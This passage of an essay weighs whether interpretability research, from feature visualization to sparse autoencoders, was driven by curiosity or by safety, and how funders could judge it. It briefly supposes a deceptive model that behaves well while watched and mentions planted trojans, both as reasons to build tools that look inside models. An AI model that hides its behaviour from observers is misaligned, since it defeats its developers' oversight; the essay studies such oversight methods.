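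Anthropic expected such checks to become a key part of testing its most capable models. If they do, newer tools will deserve most of the direct credit. Feature visualization gave the researchers a way of thinking about networks, but the tool they now use most, the sparse autoencoder, came from signal processing.

### The dispute over scientific appeal

Some critics believe that interpretability researchers chose their problems for scientific appeal and justified them by safety afterwards. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie expressed a broader doubt in the title of his August 2023 essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. A theory of impact is an argument for how research will lead to some good, and Olah's four routes to safety are examples.

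In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe two communities of interpretability researchers, one from language processing and one with ties to AI safety. If both use similar methods, calling a project "safety research" may reflect its authors' community more than the work they did.

Two of the field's researchers have provided evidence that supports the critics. Casper and colleagues observed that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown faults, despite the attention they received. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expected the field to attract researchers because it offered quick results, needed little computing power and suited traditional scientific virtues. All three would make the work attractive even if it did nothing to reduce risk.

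Defenders reply that safety needs basic understanding. Amodei likens watching a model's behaviour for signs of deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. A deceptive model would behave well while being watched, so developers need a way to see how it reaches its answers. This is a good argument for looking inside models, but it doesn't show that any particular tool works. Geirhos and colleagues produced false pictures with feature visualization, which shows that a tool for looking inside can give misleading results too.

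They also argue that scientific appeal attracts able people. Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and biologists who study complex systems, because their experience of tracing connections in living things would carry over. Amodei urged neuroscientists to join, pointing out that it is much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains.

How much this helps depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Suppose that interpretability attracts 40 researchers and a quarter of them produce work that reduces risk. If all 40 would otherwise have worked on image compression, safety gains ten useful projects. If they would otherwise have worked on other safety problems, and half of them would have succeeded, safety gets ten useful projects instead of 20. Neither side has the figures to settle this, and the answer probably varies from person to person.

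Casper and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability tools by whether they help with useful tasks. This is clearly right for tools offered to auditors, because an auditor who trusts a bad tool may approve a dangerous system. It is less clearly right for basic research, because a strict test in 2018 might have ended the study of neurons in image classifiers before anyone could apply its ideas to language models. A looser rule would let researchers explore freely but require a practical test before they claim that a method makes AI safer.

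### What timing and usefulness can prove

A safety rationale can be true even if researchers gave it late, because whether pictures help people find faults depends on how networks and people work. A reason may also come late because it wasn't available earlier, as with the 2018 proposal to have people rate a network's reasoning, which relied on a newer training method.

A late reason does deserve extra scrutiny, because researchers who enjoy a subject have an incentive to find benefits in it. Suppose they would claim a safety benefit 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. For someone who began at even odds, the claim would raise the chance that the benefit is real only to

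0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The claim is therefore almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against the benefit. Only a test can do that.

Later usefulness to safety doesn't show that researchers had a safety motive all along. Sparse autoencoders were developed for signal processing, and Casper and colleagues' most successful way of finding trojans came from earlier attacks on classifiers. The researchers behind those methods weren't trying to make language models safe. Failure doesn't prove that a motive was absent, either. In 2018, Olah and his co-authors gave safety as a reason for their work, and the poor results of their kind of feature visualization in 2023 don't make that reason insincere.

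The origins of feature visualization still matter to anyone deciding what to fund. Its usefulness to safety researchers is a reason to support curious people with no plan for safety if curiosity produced the ideas, or people concerned about AI if that concern produced them.

The funder would also have to count the projects that failed. Feature visualization attracts attention because some of its ideas proved useful, but if 50 equally interesting projects from 2015 led nowhere, the success rate for that kind of research would be about 2%. No one seems to have made such a count for early deep learning research, so we can't tell from one well-known case which kind of project is the better investment.

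Motives also help predict what researchers will do when an interesting problem stops being useful, since safety gives them a reason to switch but curiosity may keep them working on it. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for practical tests as well as new methods. The Future of Life Institute supported Casper's work on planted trojans, and Open Philanthropy supported Wieland Brendel, a senior author of the paper on misleading pictures. Both funders were concerned with AI risk, and both helped pay for evidence of the method's weaknesses.
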